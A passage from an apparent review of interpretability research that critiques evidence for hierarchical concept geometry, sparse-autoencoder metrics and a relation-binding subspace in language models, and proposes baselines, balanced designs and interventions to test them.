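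Critics reran the published code on emotions and on five nonsense categories, each containing around a hundred unrelated words. The nonsense categories produced the same right angles and simplices as the animals. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025), the critics argue that the results are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. Gemma's vectors have 2,048 dimensions, and the cosine of two random directions in a space that large has a standard deviation of only 0.02. We should therefore expect right angles by default, whereas large cosines are common by chance in the four dimensions of the CBR heatmaps.

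High dimensionality does not fully explain the nonsense result, because ℓ(animal) appears in both vectors in the claim, so they are not independent. If ℓ(animal) and ℓ(mammal) were unrelated vectors of equal length, the cosine between ℓ(animal) and ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal) would be −0.71, far from the 0 of a right angle.

Overlap between the categories supplies the missing part of the explanation. Take 100 animal words, 25 of them mammals, and suppose that their vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so that the geometry contains no information about meaning. Let ℓ be the plain average of a category's vectors, which is simpler than Park and colleagues' estimate. The two averages share 25 words, so

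ℓ(animal) · ℓ(mammal) = 25 / (100 × 25) = 1/100

ℓ(animal) · ℓ(animal) = 100 / (100 × 100) = 1/100

The difference is exactly zero. Any category made of unrelated words will be at right angles to the step towards any of its subsets.

Park and colleagues conceded that their first version had too few baselines and added several in an October 2024 revision. When they replaced the parent concept with a random one, the right angles disappeared, so high dimensionality alone did not cause them. They also shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, so that "dog" might receive the vector for "sandwich". The right angles remained, as the calculation predicts, because a shuffled mammal category is still a subset of the shuffled animal category.

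Their third baseline separated overlap from meaning. They split the words used for estimation so that the vector for a concept and the vector for its parent no longer came from overlapping sets. In the simple model, ℓ(animal) · ℓ(mammal) then becomes zero, and the cosine in the claim falls to

−√(n_mammal / (n_mammal + n_animal))

where each n is the number of words in that average. With four times as many animal words as mammal words, this is −0.45. Real animal words could behave differently if they have a common component, because two separate samples of them would both contain it. Park and colleagues found this difference: the shuffled vectors lost their right angles under the split, and the original vectors kept them.

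The reply is strong on this point because it removes the overlap that explains the nonsense result and shows that the real hierarchy passes a test that the shuffled one fails. The critics still held to their conclusion in 2025. Their case is stronger on the simplices, since any four points not in one plane form a tetrahedron. Park and colleagues replied that their theory also predicts the length of the vectors and places each category's words close to the corners, though they acknowledged some scatter. Length is a more useful test than shape because the average of 100 unrelated unit vectors has a length of only about 0.1, so the corners for nonsense categories should lie close to the centre. An informal replication with words drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary did find smaller simplices.

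One of the critics' examples was also flawed. They expected joy and sadness to point in opposite directions, but their plot seemed to show them at right angles. Park and colleagues replied that the plot had not used an estimate of joy. With an estimate of joy, the cosine between sadness and joy was 0.22, and the cosine between sadness and the difference of the two was 0.68. They also argued that joy and sadness need not be opposites, because some contexts make words for both more likely.

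Beating a shuffled baseline does not show what causes a geometry. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, agree that the hierarchical geometry is "real and robust", but derive an approximate version of it from how often words appear near one another. The model therefore needs no special mechanism for hierarchies. They observe that words closer together in WordNet co-occur more often, and prove from this that the principal components of simple word vectors separate broad branches first, such as animals from plants, and finer ones later, such as birds from fish. They confirmed the pattern in word2vec, a much older method that gives each word one fixed vector, and in Gemma's unembedding vectors.

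These results do not transfer directly to the CBR subspace. Park and colleagues' method covers only the unembedding layer and single-token concepts, as *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out, whereas the CBR analysis uses activations from the middle of the model. But both kinds of baseline have counterparts in the similarity test.

The counterpart of a nonsense category is a text in which no two relations are similar. With invented verbs, it might read, "Bob daxes as a coach and wugs as an editor. Yet he fleeps as a guard and zorps as a student." If the first two jobs still formed one block and the last two another, the blocks in the 2to2 texts would not be evidence of meaning. The main job stories are already close to this design, because current, dream, previous and disliked jobs do not fall into two obvious pairs. The city stories would be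 less suitable, since *born in* and *lives in* state facts and *loves* and *dislikes* state attitudes.

A baseline analogous to word2vec would use no language model. The researcher would average fixed vectors for the few words before each job and compute the cosines between these averages. "Works as" and "serves as" appear in similar contexts, so their vectors may already be similar. If this baseline produced equally clear blocks, a trace of nearby words in each activation could explain the heatmaps, even if the model had not bound the job to Bob.

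### Untrained weights

An untrained language model provides a baseline for the whole analysis. Its weights are random, but it processes the same tokens through the same layers, so any pattern in its activations comes from the text, the architecture or the method.

The best-known recent example concerns sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reconstruct each activation from a few active units out of many thousands. Researchers hope that each unit corresponds to one understandable feature, and they often score the units automatically. A language model reads passages in which a unit is active and writes an explanation of the unit. A model then uses the explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in other passages are ones on which the unit is active. The unit's interpretability score rises with the accuracy of these judgments.

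Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on 100 million tokens and scored 100 randomly chosen units from each. For comparison, they used the models' original untrained weights and two versions of the trained models with new random weights, one of which kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent input tokens). They also ran the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every input token.

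In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped across layers, and the noise version stayed near chance. In the smaller models, the randomised versions scored relatively low, but the gap between them and the trained versions narrowed as model size increased. Heap and colleagues note that an earlier study by Bricken and others found a clear difference between trained and random one-layer models.

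A common objection is that single-token features explain the similarity. Even a random network gives related activations to each occurrence of "span", so an autoencoder can learn a unit that responds only to "span". This unit scores highly because the explanation "active on the word *span*" is easy to write and verify. On this view, the finding exposes a weakness in the score and does not show that autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

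Heap and colleagues' own measurements support the objection. They calculated how widely each unit's activity was spread over different tokens. Activity was concentrated on one or a few tokens in the randomised models, while in the trained model the spread increased in later layers, as we would expect if units there respond to more abstract features. The objection explains why the scores are similar, but it doesn't change the main conclusion that a high average score is not evidence that a method has recovered learned computation.

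Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. In one version, the directions that the units add to the reconstruction stayed at their random starting values. In another, the conditions that activate the units did. A third let the directions move, but only while their cosine with the starting value stayed at 0.8 or higher. The main comparison gave the following scores:

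| Measure | Partly random autoencoders | Fully trained autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Variance reconstructed | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts with single units | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These baselines are only partly random. A cosine of 0.8 leaves 36 per cent of a direction's squared length free to adapt, and the other two versions still train half of the autoencoder. However, Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features that occurred at different frequencies. Four types of autoencoder each reconstructed about 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. An autoencoder can therefore score well on standard measures even when its decomposition is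 mostly wrong.

For the CBR test, the most informative random-network baseline would keep the trained embeddings and randomise all other weights. Attention in this network still mixes earlier tokens into later ones, so the activation of "editor" may contain a trace of "serves". If that trace is enough to produce the blocks, they can appear without the model having classified the relation. The researcher would have to refit the projection on the random network, because the CBR directions have no particular role there.

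*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that such comparisons should become formal hypothesis tests. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that predicted the photographs' emotional content, because it did not correct for the number of tests. The paper reproduces the effect with 300 sentences from film reviews and a fully randomised BERT. Some principal components correlated with review sentiment at the usual threshold of p < 0.05, which about one test in twenty will pass by chance.

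A standard correction for multiple tests removes this error. Effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than those in a randomised network are harder to handle. For these, the paper recommends repeating the analysis on many random networks and comparing the real result with the resulting distribution. The p-value is calculated as for a set of random matrices, with networks in place of matrices. The paper also suggests intermediate baselines, such as randomising only some layers or using a checkpoint from partway through training. According to the paper, such baselines should also resolve much of the mismatch between measurements and claims, as when researchers treat a probe's success in decoding a concept as evidence that the model computes it. The paper describes a deeper problem, which is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same system equally well. For example,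 blocks that appeared only in the trained model would show that training matters, but either relation meaning or tone could still explain them.

### A projection that should pass

The baselines so far reduce the risk of seeing meaning where there is none. A positive control also reduces the risk of missing meaning that is there, and it provides a scale for judging how clear a pattern is.

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, built a suitable kind of projection for Llama-2-7b. They started from attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Earlier work had identified concept heads, which copy the meaning of a word, and token heads, which copy its exact form. The product of two of a head's weight matrices, O and V, determines what the head extracts from an activation and passes on. Feucht and colleagues added these products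 over the 80 strongest concept heads:

L = Σ OV

Multiplying an activation by the matrix L keeps mainly what the concept heads would copy. A second matrix is built from the 80 strongest token heads, and a third, which serves as a baseline, is built from all the heads.

They tested the matrices on analogies. They gave the model each word separately after a fixed phrase such as "She travelled to", took the activation of the word's last token, and multiplied it by the matrix. They then calculated, for example, Athens − Greece + China and checked whether the nearest word in the task was Beijing. Accuracy was 80 per cent with the concept matrix and 47 per cent with the original activations. The concept matrix also did better than the token and all-heads matrices on capitals and family words. The token matrix did best on changes of spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing.

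The method is useful as a control because each matrix succeeds on one kind of task and does worse on the other, so the advantage does not come from just any transformation of the activations. Feucht and colleagues also found that 256 dimensions, one sixteenth of the original number, were enough to preserve the accuracy. The CBR heatmaps use only four, so a fair comparison would also need a version of the concept matrix reduced to four dimensions.

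The concept matrix targets the meaning of words, so it would not be an ideal positive control for the existing CBR texts. It should place "writer" near "editor" in any text, but it need not place "coach" near "editor" just because Bob holds both jobs. It would suit a version of the test in which the attribute words had a known pattern of similarity. For relations, the researcher could fit a projection to relation meaning on texts that present the same relations in every order, then apply it to new relations. If this projection showed clear blocks and the CBR projection showed faint ones, the CBR subspace would hold little of the available information about meaning. If neither showed blocks, the test would be too insensitive to support a conclusion.

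### The comparisons in the CBR similarity test

Dai and colleagues describe only the random matrix as a baseline for the similarity test, which measures cosines between similar relations. They used random indices, PCA and ICA only to judge how well PLS predicts the indices.

If the researchers have kept the activations, they could make the shuffled-index and variance-matched heatmaps, as well as heatmaps for the main job stories, without running the language model again. Texts with invented verbs would require new runs, and an untrained model would require both new runs and a new fit. Of these, the invented verbs test the study's conclusion most directly, because they remove the similarity in meaning but keep the order of the jobs, the full stop and the contrast word.

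## Moving tokens, reordering relations and changing the domain

Using invented verbs would remove a text's meaning but keep its order. Researchers can also do roughly the reverse by keeping the facts and moving them, so that the different kinds of position no longer change together. These tests have ruled out most simple positional explanations for the subspaces reported in 2024 and 2026, but they have not yet separated the order in which a text introduces its relations from what those relations mean.

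### Moving tokens without changing ranks

In 2024, Dai and colleagues put phrases of different lengths, such as "OK", "I see that" and "There is no particular reason", in front of their lists of boxes, which shifts the tokens' positions but leaves the boxes' ranks unchanged. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how consistently two quantities rise together, to compare each box's value on the ordering direction with its rank and with the length of the phrase. The correlation was high for rank and almost zero for length.

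A phrase at the front does not change the gaps between boxes, so a count of tokens from the start of the list would pass this test as easily as a true rank. A second set of texts deals with that possibility by repeating a dummy statement, which adds tokens but no new box:

- the PC is in Box Z, the PC is in Box Z, the apple is in Box E
- the PC is in Box Z, the apple is in Box E, the bell is in Box F

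Box E in the upper text and Box F in the lower one have the same token position, but E is the second distinct box and F is the third. Dai and colleagues applied PCA only to boxes matched for token position and again found a direction along which rank increases.

The study presents this as evidence against token position, but it also rules out clause counting, because both boxes are in the third clause. The direction seems to count distinct boxes. However, at a fixed token position, more copies of the dummy statement always mean a lower rank, so a direction that measured repetition would give the same result. This is unlikely, because the original lists contain no repetition and give a similar arrangement. Projecting the matched boxes onto the direction fitted to the original lists would be a cleaner check.

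In a third set of texts, a run of interjections ("ah, ah, ...") between the first and second boxes pushes the second past the last box's original token position. Dai and colleagues then moved the activation for the first box one step along the ordering direction. The model tended to answer with the contents of the second box, as it did without the interjections. If the direction encoded token position, the step would have led the model to an interjection.

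Dai and colleagues also used the texts that mention objects and boxes without relating them, such as one that mentions an apple and adds that "somewhere else there is Box E". They compared each object's value on the ordering direction with the value for the box mentioned alongside it. The rank correlation was only slightly lower than in texts where the object was in the box.

Even this small drop may come from more varied wording rather than the missing relation, because the unrelated texts use several randomly chosen sentence patterns and the original texts use one. The test also removes the relation instead of replacing it with one of a different meaning. It therefore shows that the direction does not depend on a stated relation, but not how the direction would differ between "is in" and "is missing from" in the same text.

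### Counting words and names

Other researchers have found similar counts of different items. Nanda, in *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*, gave GPT-2 Small a fixed opening of about 19 tokens followed by seven random words, each one to three tokens long. Because word lengths vary, the second word in one text can end at the same token position as the third word in another. A linear classifier used the activation of each word's last token after layer 3 to predict the word's place among the seven. The test words were absent from the classifier's training data. Among words ending at the same token position, the predictions tended strongly towards the correct place, clearly for early words and much less so for later ones.

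Nanda describes the work as a few hours of rough experiments and lists several problems. The word numbers are not balanced across token positions, and the post gives no accuracy figure. A leading space on a word's last token is a subtler cue to the word number, because it appears only if the word is a single token, and at a fixed token position a short last word makes a higher word number more likely.

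The design is simple enough to calculate whether these cues could explain the result. The second word ends at the fourth token after the opening if the first two words have lengths 1+3, 2+2 or 3+1, which has a probability of 3/9. The third word ends there if the lengths are 1+1+2, 1+2+1 or 2+1+1, which has a probability of 3/27. If the word ending there has one token, the odds are 1/9 to 2/27, or 3 to 2, in favour of the second word, and they are higher still if it is longer. A classifier that used only the token position and the length of that word would therefore do best by always predicting "second" at this position. Nanda's classifier predicted "third" for most of the third words there, so it must have used information about the earlier words.

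Random padding weakens the link between rank and token position. In *Gradient descent finds parametric manifolds*, Ransome used texts in which up to six people in a restaurant each fill a container with a drink, and in many of the experiments added random padding before and inside the texts. In Qwen3-14B, linear probes on the names recovered a person's rank with 98 per cent accuracy. Ransome calls the results preliminary. The texts introduce the people in the same order as they state the facts about them, so the results do not show whether the model counts names or facts.

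These results cover fairly short texts; the CBR stories are about a paragraph long. Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted filler sentences such as "this is a known fact" between the groups in a list, with up to 500 tokens in each gap. The mix of mechanisms Gemma-2-2b used to answer changed little as the text grew to about ten times its original length. With 10,000 tokens of padding, however, the positional signal had almost vanished for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. A rank can therefore be independent of token position over a few sentences and still fade over several pages.

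Moving tokens is also not a sufficient test if a probe can recognise the words themselves. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) trained probes to read how deeply a bracket is nested, from 0 to 10, in three models. The probes were at least 99 per cent accurate on the training data but only 53 to 57 per cent accurate on new data, where guessing would give about 9 per cent. Bassi and Tomar suggest that the probes had learned which bracket characters tended to occur at which depth. Probes for the column number in a table were more than 98 per cent accurate on new data in all three models. A good test therefore changes the vocabulary as well as the positions. The CBR study does this only when it moves a projection from one domain to another.

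### Shuffled and shortened lists

For the CBR stories, Dai and colleagues changed the sentences about the second and third entities and left those about the first alone. In one city story, the second person, Eric, hails from Portland, lives in Boston, loves Dallas and finds Chicago unappealing. The shuffled version begins with his fondness for Dallas and mentions Portland third. A shortened version, which the study calls ablated, keeps only Portland and Dallas. The indices stay the same because the first person, Ross, has already introduced all four relations. For "Dallas", the versions compare as follows:

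| | Original | Shuffled | Shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in Eric's list | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Relation index | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Relation meaning | loved city | loved city | loved city |

The grid kept its overall shape in all versions, although individual points moved somewhat. A projection fitted to one version predicted the indices in another with an R² of about 0.8. These tests used 15 components, so this R² does not describe the two-dimensional grid in the plots.

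The score is too high for a relation axis that records only an attribute's place in its list. If the second and third lists are in random order, such an axis has an average squared error of 2.5 for those two people and 0 for the first, or 1.67 overall. The relation index has a variance of 1.25, so its R² would be −0.33. The study gives a single score for both indices. If that score is the average of the two, it could be at most 0.33, even with a perfect reading of the entity index. If the shuffle only swaps the first and third facts, as in Eric's case, the maximum would be 0.47.

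A partial role for surface order is harder to exclude. Suppose the projection gives a value halfway between the relation index and the place in the list, so that "Dallas" gives 2 in the shuffled text. With a perfect entity index, the average score would be 0.83 for random orders and 0.87 for the simple swap, close to what the study reports. The drop to 0.8 could also come entirely from GPT-4o-mini's new wording. A fresh rewrite of each story in its original order would control for this. A more direct test would compare the average value for loved cities listed first with the average for those listed third.

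Neither change separates introduction order from relation meaning. Ross's sentences still introduce the birthplace, the current home, the loved city and the disliked city in that order, so a loved city always has relation index 3. The words "has a fondness for" also move with "Dallas", so a model that stores information about this phrase would pass the test as easily as one that stores the order of relations in Ross's sentences. Dai and colleagues test introduction order against surface order and take the result as support for introduction order. The result supports relation meaning equally well, but they did not include it as a hypothesis.

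### Interleaved facts and incomplete lists

Shuffling within a list keeps each person's facts together, so the entity index still matches progress through the text. Entity 1 appears in the first third of the facts, entity 2 in the middle third and entity 3 in the last. Dai and colleagues broke this link by interleaving facts about different entities, as in the text about the window, the glass and the keyboard. One version gives a single fact about each object before returning to the first, and two others give two or three.

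The interleaved stories give good evidence that the entity index does not simply encode progress through the text or sentence number. Suppose a projection assigned the first four facts to entity 1, the next four to entity 2 and the last four to entity 3. It would be right every time in the main stories, but its R² would be exactly 0 in each of the three interleaved versions. Dai and colleagues found that PLS still predicted the indices well in all three versions, and that projections fitted to one version remained largely accurate on the others.

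The interleaved texts provide less evidence about the relation index, because the printed examples still introduce the relations in the usual order, with manufacturing first and the ban last, and each object's facts also follow that order.

The 13 variants with incomplete lists change which entity introduces a relation. In the simplest variant, the third person is the first to love a city, while in others it is the second or first person. The relation index therefore cannot be copied from a relation's position in the first person's list. The R² of about 0.95 for these variants is not directly comparable with the 0.8 for shuffled texts, because the projections were fitted to each variant separately, whereas those used on the shuffled texts had not been fitted to texts of that kind.

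Dai and colleagues list all 13 patterns, and in every one the relations first appear in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. In the city examples, these numbers stand for birthplace, home, loved city and disliked city, as in the main stories. Introduction order and meaning therefore predict the same labels in every pattern.

### From one domain to another

Changing the domain separates a relation's index from its specific meaning. Relation 3, for example, is *previous job* in the job stories but *exported to* in the country stories. A projection that had learned only the meanings of the job relations would not be expected to assign index 3 to *exported to*.

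In the March 2026 version of the study, Dai and colleagues applied projections fitted in one domain to the others and obtained R² values typically between 0.45 and 0.8, which they called a moderate level of generality. In April, they concluded from the variation between domains that a single projection for all domains was unlikely.

The combined score again makes the result hard to interpret. It averages the R² values for the entity index and the relation index, so a perfect entity index with no information about the relation index would score 0.5. The scores at the lower end could therefore come from the entity index alone. But a score of 0.8 requires an R² of at least 0.6 for the relation index, so for the best pairs of domains, the relation axis must respond to something that the two domains share.

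That could be introduction order or place in the list, which normally match in the main stories. It could also be tone, since the fourth relation is negative in the country, city and job stories (*banned in*, *dislikes*, *disliked job*) but not in the other two domains, where it is *boss* or *favourite*. Scoring the relation index separately for each pair of domains would show whether transfer is weaker when the tone does not match.

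Shuffling the texts and changing the domain seem to be complementary tests. Shuffling rules out place in the list as the full explanation, and transfer to the new domain counts against specific meaning. Introduction order is compatible with both results, but so is a mixture of signals, because a projection with 15 components has room for several. The predictions could rely on relation meaning for shuffled texts and on place in the list for new domains.

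Dai and colleagues could make both changes at once with existing material, since they shuffled the stories in all five domains. They would fit the projection on the original job stories and apply it to shuffled country stories. When "exported to Turkey" comes first in an object's list, the projected value would be about 1 if transfer relies on place in the list, and still about 3 if the projection tracks introduction order.

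### Translation vectors

Scores between 0.45 and 0.8 could result from a uniform shift in the readings rather than from a new domain scrambling the indices. If every reading shifts by half a step and nothing else changes, R² falls to 0.63 for the entity index and 0.8 for the relation index, an average of 0.71. Shifts of about 0.4 to 0.7 of a step in both indices would cover the whole range that the March version reports, while keeping the cells in perfect order.

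The April version proposes a similar explanation. Dai and colleagues suggest that each domain adds its own component to the activations, and that a translation vector can compensate for it. For entity index *e* and relation index *r*, the vector from domain 2 to domain 1 is

Δ(*e*, *r*) = mean of *h*₁(*e*, *r*) − mean of *h*₂(*e*, *r*)

where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are activations from the two domains. They add Δ(*e*, *r*) to each activation from domain 2 and apply the projection fitted in domain 1. This raised the R² scores, which they take as evidence that the subspace shifts between domains in a consistent way.

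Each of the twelve cells has its own vector, so choosing the right one requires already knowing the indices that the projection is supposed to predict. The formula also guarantees most of the improvement, because adding the difference between the two means to every activation in a domain 2 cell moves that cell's mean exactly to the mean of the corresponding domain 1 cell.

Suppose that domain 2's activations contain no index information and have the same mean in every cell. The translation would still centre activations labelled (2, 3) where domain 1 has its cell (2, 3), so the projection would give 2 and 3 on average. The R² could be high even though all the index information came from the labels.

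Dai and colleagues found that the translation vector did better than several alternatives, including random vectors and versions of it with a random length or direction. But a random direction destroys both the domain correction and any index information in the vector, so the comparison does not show which of them raised the score. A matrix trained to map activations from domain 2 to domain 1 also did worse, but it receives only the activation, while the correct cell is already chosen for the translation vector.

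The most informative comparison is between applying the projection to the translation vector alone and applying it to the untranslated activations. In some cases, the vector alone predicted the indices better. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the vector may therefore carry index information, but they consider this only a partial explanation because the vector alone did worse in other cases, such as object to city and job to city. Those cases do not rule out the possibility that the vector carries index information, because a vector can predict the indices poorly by itself and still move every cell to the right place when added to the activations.

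Their theoretical account relies on superposition, the idea that a model stores more features than it has dimensions, so that the directions for different features overlap. In simplified form, an activation from domain 1 is

*h*₁ = *f*(index) · *v*(index) + *f*₁ · *v*(context)

where each *v* is a direction and each *f* states how strongly the feature is present. An activation from domain 2 has *f*₂ in place of *f*₁. Because the two directions are not at right angles, a projection fitted to the indices also picks up some of the context, and a change of domain shifts its readings. The account is plausible and would explain offsets like the half-step in the example.

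It also makes a prediction that the study's method does not test. The context term is the same for every cell, so a single vector for the whole domain should be enough:

Δ = mean of all *h*₁ − mean of all *h*₂

If both domains contain the cells in equal proportions, the index terms cancel in this difference and should also cancel in each of the twelve separate vectors. If the indices can be predicted from one of those vectors alone, the index component must differ between the two domains, which contradicts the simplest version of the account.

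Using one vector per domain would not reveal which cell an activation belongs to, so any improvement would be evidence for a common structure. This means centring the new domain on its own mean before applying the projection. A second control would keep the twelve vectors but shuffle the index labels in domain 2 before computing them. If the R² stayed high, the method itself would be supplying the indices.

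### Real documents

Dai and colleagues found that predictions on Re-DocRED were best for the documents most similar to the training set, and they cite this as support for the superposition account. They measured similarity with a sentence-embedding model, which turns a passage into a vector for comparison. On the superposition account, if similar documents have similar context components, the projection should need little correction for them.

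The result also fits the earlier explanation that the projection has learned typical indices for particular relations. The study's shuffled-index control cannot rule this out. A stronger baseline would ignore the activations and predict each relation's index from its type alone, using that type's average index in the training documents. If the projection did no better than this baseline on a group of test documents, its score on them would not be evidence that the model tracks the order of relations.

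### Varying the order of introduction

None of these tests changes the order in which relations of fixed meaning first appear. A suitable text is easy to write: "Sean dreams of being a builder, dislikes being a chef, works as a guard and used to be a student. Luke used to be a judge, works as a coach, dislikes being an artist and dreams of being an actor." The three explanations for the relation axis now give a different number for each of Luke's jobs:

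| | Place in Luke's list | Order of introduction | Label in the main stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| judge (previous job) | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| coach (current job) | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| artist (disliked job) | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| actor (dream job) | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Four relations can appear in 24 orders. Using each order equally often balances every relation across the four indices and varies which relations are neighbours. Four rotated orders would also balance the indices, but the dream job would still come directly after the current job in three of them. The facts about later people should have independent random orders, so that a relation's place in the list is uncorrelated with its order of introduction. The analysis should leave out the first person, for whom the two are always identical.

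The existing projection can be tested on such texts without refitting. For each attribute, the researcher takes the predicted relation index and estimates

reading = β₀ + β₁ · place in list + β₂ · order of introduction + β₃ · label in the main stories + error

In a balanced design, the three predictors are uncorrelated, so each coefficient measures one explanation separately. If the axis encodes only introduction order, β₂ should be close to 1 and the other two close to 0. If it encodes the meanings learned from the main stories, β₃ should be close to 1 instead.

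A large β₃ would not prove that the model fails to track order. Suppose an activation is the sum of an order component *o*(*k*), a meaning component *m*(*r*) and noise, where *k* is the order of introduction and *r* identifies the relation. With *k* as the only label, the first PLS direction is proportional to

Cov(*o*(*k*), *k*) + Cov(*m*(*r*), *k*)

In the main stories, *k* and *r* apparently always match, so the fit combines both components and gives more weight to whichever varies more. The old projection may therefore track meaning even though the activations also encode order.

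The projection therefore has to be refitted on the new texts. When every relation appears equally often at every index, the second covariance is zero and meaning no longer helps to predict order. The researcher would fit the projection on some of the 24 orders and test it on the others. An R² close to 1 for the later people would show that the activations encode introduction order linearly. An R² close to 0 would be strong evidence that the relation axis in the original study was not an index. Fitting a separate classifier for the four meanings to the same activations would show whether the model represents both order and meaning.

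GPT-4o-mini may restore a more natural order when it rewrites the texts as stories, for example by moving the current job to the front. Dai and colleagues found a similar grid for the template sentences, so the experiment could start with these sentences and add the rewritten stories after checking their order.

Refitting the projection would also make the similarity test much easier to interpret, because the meanings of the relations would no longer help predict their labels. If the refitted projection still placed similar relations close together when dissimilar ones stood between them, the subspace that encodes order would also represent something of what the relations mean.

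## Interventions on the subspace

Fitting a subspace, even on well-balanced texts, shows only what a researcher can read from the activations. The model may not use that information, as Bogdan and Lindsey found for the second copy of a character's traits. An intervention tests whether it does. The researcher changes an activation along the subspace's directions during a run, leaves the other directions alone, and checks whether the model's answer changes as predicted. If the model uses the entity index of "coach", changing it from 2 to 1 should make the model more likely to answer that Paul, not Bob, is the coach.

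### Swapping binding labels

Feng and Steinhardt reversed a model's answers by adding and subtracting a single vector, Δ. They used 500 samples to estimate Δ as the average of the second country's activation minus the first's in texts like the one about Alice and Bob. They added Δ to the first country's activation and subtracted it from the second's. In the example with France and Thailand, the model then places Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris.

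Two further results make it unlikely that the edit lowered accuracy merely by damaging the activations. Swapping the labels of the two people instead of the countries reversed the answers in the same way. When Feng and Steinhardt made both swaps at once, accuracy on the original facts returned to at least 97 per cent. We would expect this if the model matches labels, because each person again shares a label with the right country, whereas two damaging edits would not normally cancel out.

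Feng and Steinhardt also tested whether the label is the token's position. Models of this type receive each token's position through a separate signal, so a researcher can change an activation's position without changing its contents. Swapping the positions of the two people had almost no effect on the answers. Swapping those of the countries had a small effect, which Feng and Steinhardt attribute to a general preference for later attributes. The model may assign labels by order, but it does not seem to look up the token's position when it uses them.

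The labels also work across tasks. Feng and Steinhardt removed the labels from the country texts, which had three pairs each, and inserted difference vectors from the same task or from others. Guessing would give an accuracy of 33 per cent. Vectors from the country task restored accuracy to 88 per cent, vectors from a task about coloured shapes to 71 per cent, and vectors from short biographies to only 47 per cent. Random vectors gave 31 per cent. At least part of the label therefore does not depend on the relation.

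These experiments could not have detected a representation of what the relation means. Both countries in a text follow the phrase "lives in the capital city of", so whatever the activations contain about that phrase cancels when we subtract one average from the other. Δ can only contain information that distinguishes the second pair from the first.

### Steps along the ordering direction

In 2024, Dai and colleagues made a graded version of this test. Let B be the matrix of the leading principal components, the first of which is the ordering direction, and let x be the activation of the letter in "Box Z contains the", where Box Z is the first of seven boxes. They replaced x with

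x* = x + αBᵀ(Bx + βv)

where v is the size of one step along the ordering direction, β is the number of steps, and α scales the whole edit. For one text, Llama2-7B gave the following answers:

| Steps added | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object that many places after the first | stone | map | coat | string | watch | meat |
| Model's answer | stone | map | map | string | watch | meat |

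The third step left the answer at "map", and the fourth skipped "coat". Dai and colleagues suggest this happens because each rank occupies a range of values, so a fixed step sometimes stays within one range and sometimes jumps over one. Across 1,000 texts, each object's logit (the score the model gives a word before converting scores to probabilities) peaked when the number of steps roughly matched the object's rank. The results were similar for five other relations, including *is sold by* and *is pushed by*.

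The formula does more than add steps. Because the principal components are at right angles and have length 1, multiplying both sides by B gives

Bx* = (1 + α)Bx + αβv

With the study's values of α = 3 and v = 2.5, the edit quadruples the starting value and adds 7.5 per step, so even an edit of zero steps would change the activation. Dai and colleagues also tried a cleaner edit that adds only the average difference between the projected activations of the first box and those of a later one. This changed the answers in much the same way.

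The match between steps and answers is stronger evidence than a fall in accuracy would be, because many interventions could make a model answer wrongly, but few would make it name the second object after one step and the fifth after four. The model therefore uses this direction, or something that changes with it, to select an object by rank. As in the binding-label experiments, all the facts in a text state the same relation, so the result does not show whether the direction encodes the relation's meaning.

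### Moving attributes across the grid

The CBR stories have four relations per person, so interventions on them could in principle affect which relation the model chooses as well as which person. Dai and colleagues ask the model questions that do not name the relation, because a direct question such as "Jose is now living in?" would let the model find the answer by matching the wording. In one story, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. The question is "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", and the answer is Berlin.

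Their first intervention maps how an attribute's logit depends on its place in the grid. They sampled 10,000 points from the plane of the first two PLS directions. For each point p and each attribute activation h from 50 stories, they computed

s = p − Wh

h* = h + αWᵀs

and recorded the attribute's logit when the question asked for that attribute. The resulting map divides into cells, one for each pair of indices. Within each cell, the attribute that belongs there has the highest logit, which falls smoothly towards the edges. Dai and colleagues conclude that the model predicts attributes according to their cell.

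The cells are weaker evidence than they appear. When p is the attribute's own location, s is zero and the edit changes nothing. Suppose that two attributes lie at 1 and 2 on the relation axis, and that moving either of them lowers its logit in proportion to the square of the distance moved. Setting p = 1.2 moves the first by 0.2 and the second by 0.8, so the first has the higher logit, and the boundary between their cells is at 1.5. Any set of separate clusters would produce such cells if moving an attribute made it harder to retrieve. The map is evidence that moving an attribute does make it harder to retrieve, but the grid of cells mostly repeats the arrangement that PLS already found.

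The map is harder to interpret because the paper gives α as −0.4, and under the printed formula a negative α moves the activation away from p. The logit would still peak at the attribute's own location, so the cells would look similar even if every edit went in the wrong direction.

A more informative version would swap the locations of "Berlin" and "Austin", then ask the same question. If the model uses the grid as a set of addresses, it should now answer "Austin".

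### The random subspace as a control

In the second experiment, Dai and colleagues perturb the attributes along the CBR directions and compare the result with a perturbation along random ones:

CBR: h* = h + αW_CBRᵀ(W_CBR h)

Random: h* = h + αW_randᵀ(W_CBR h)

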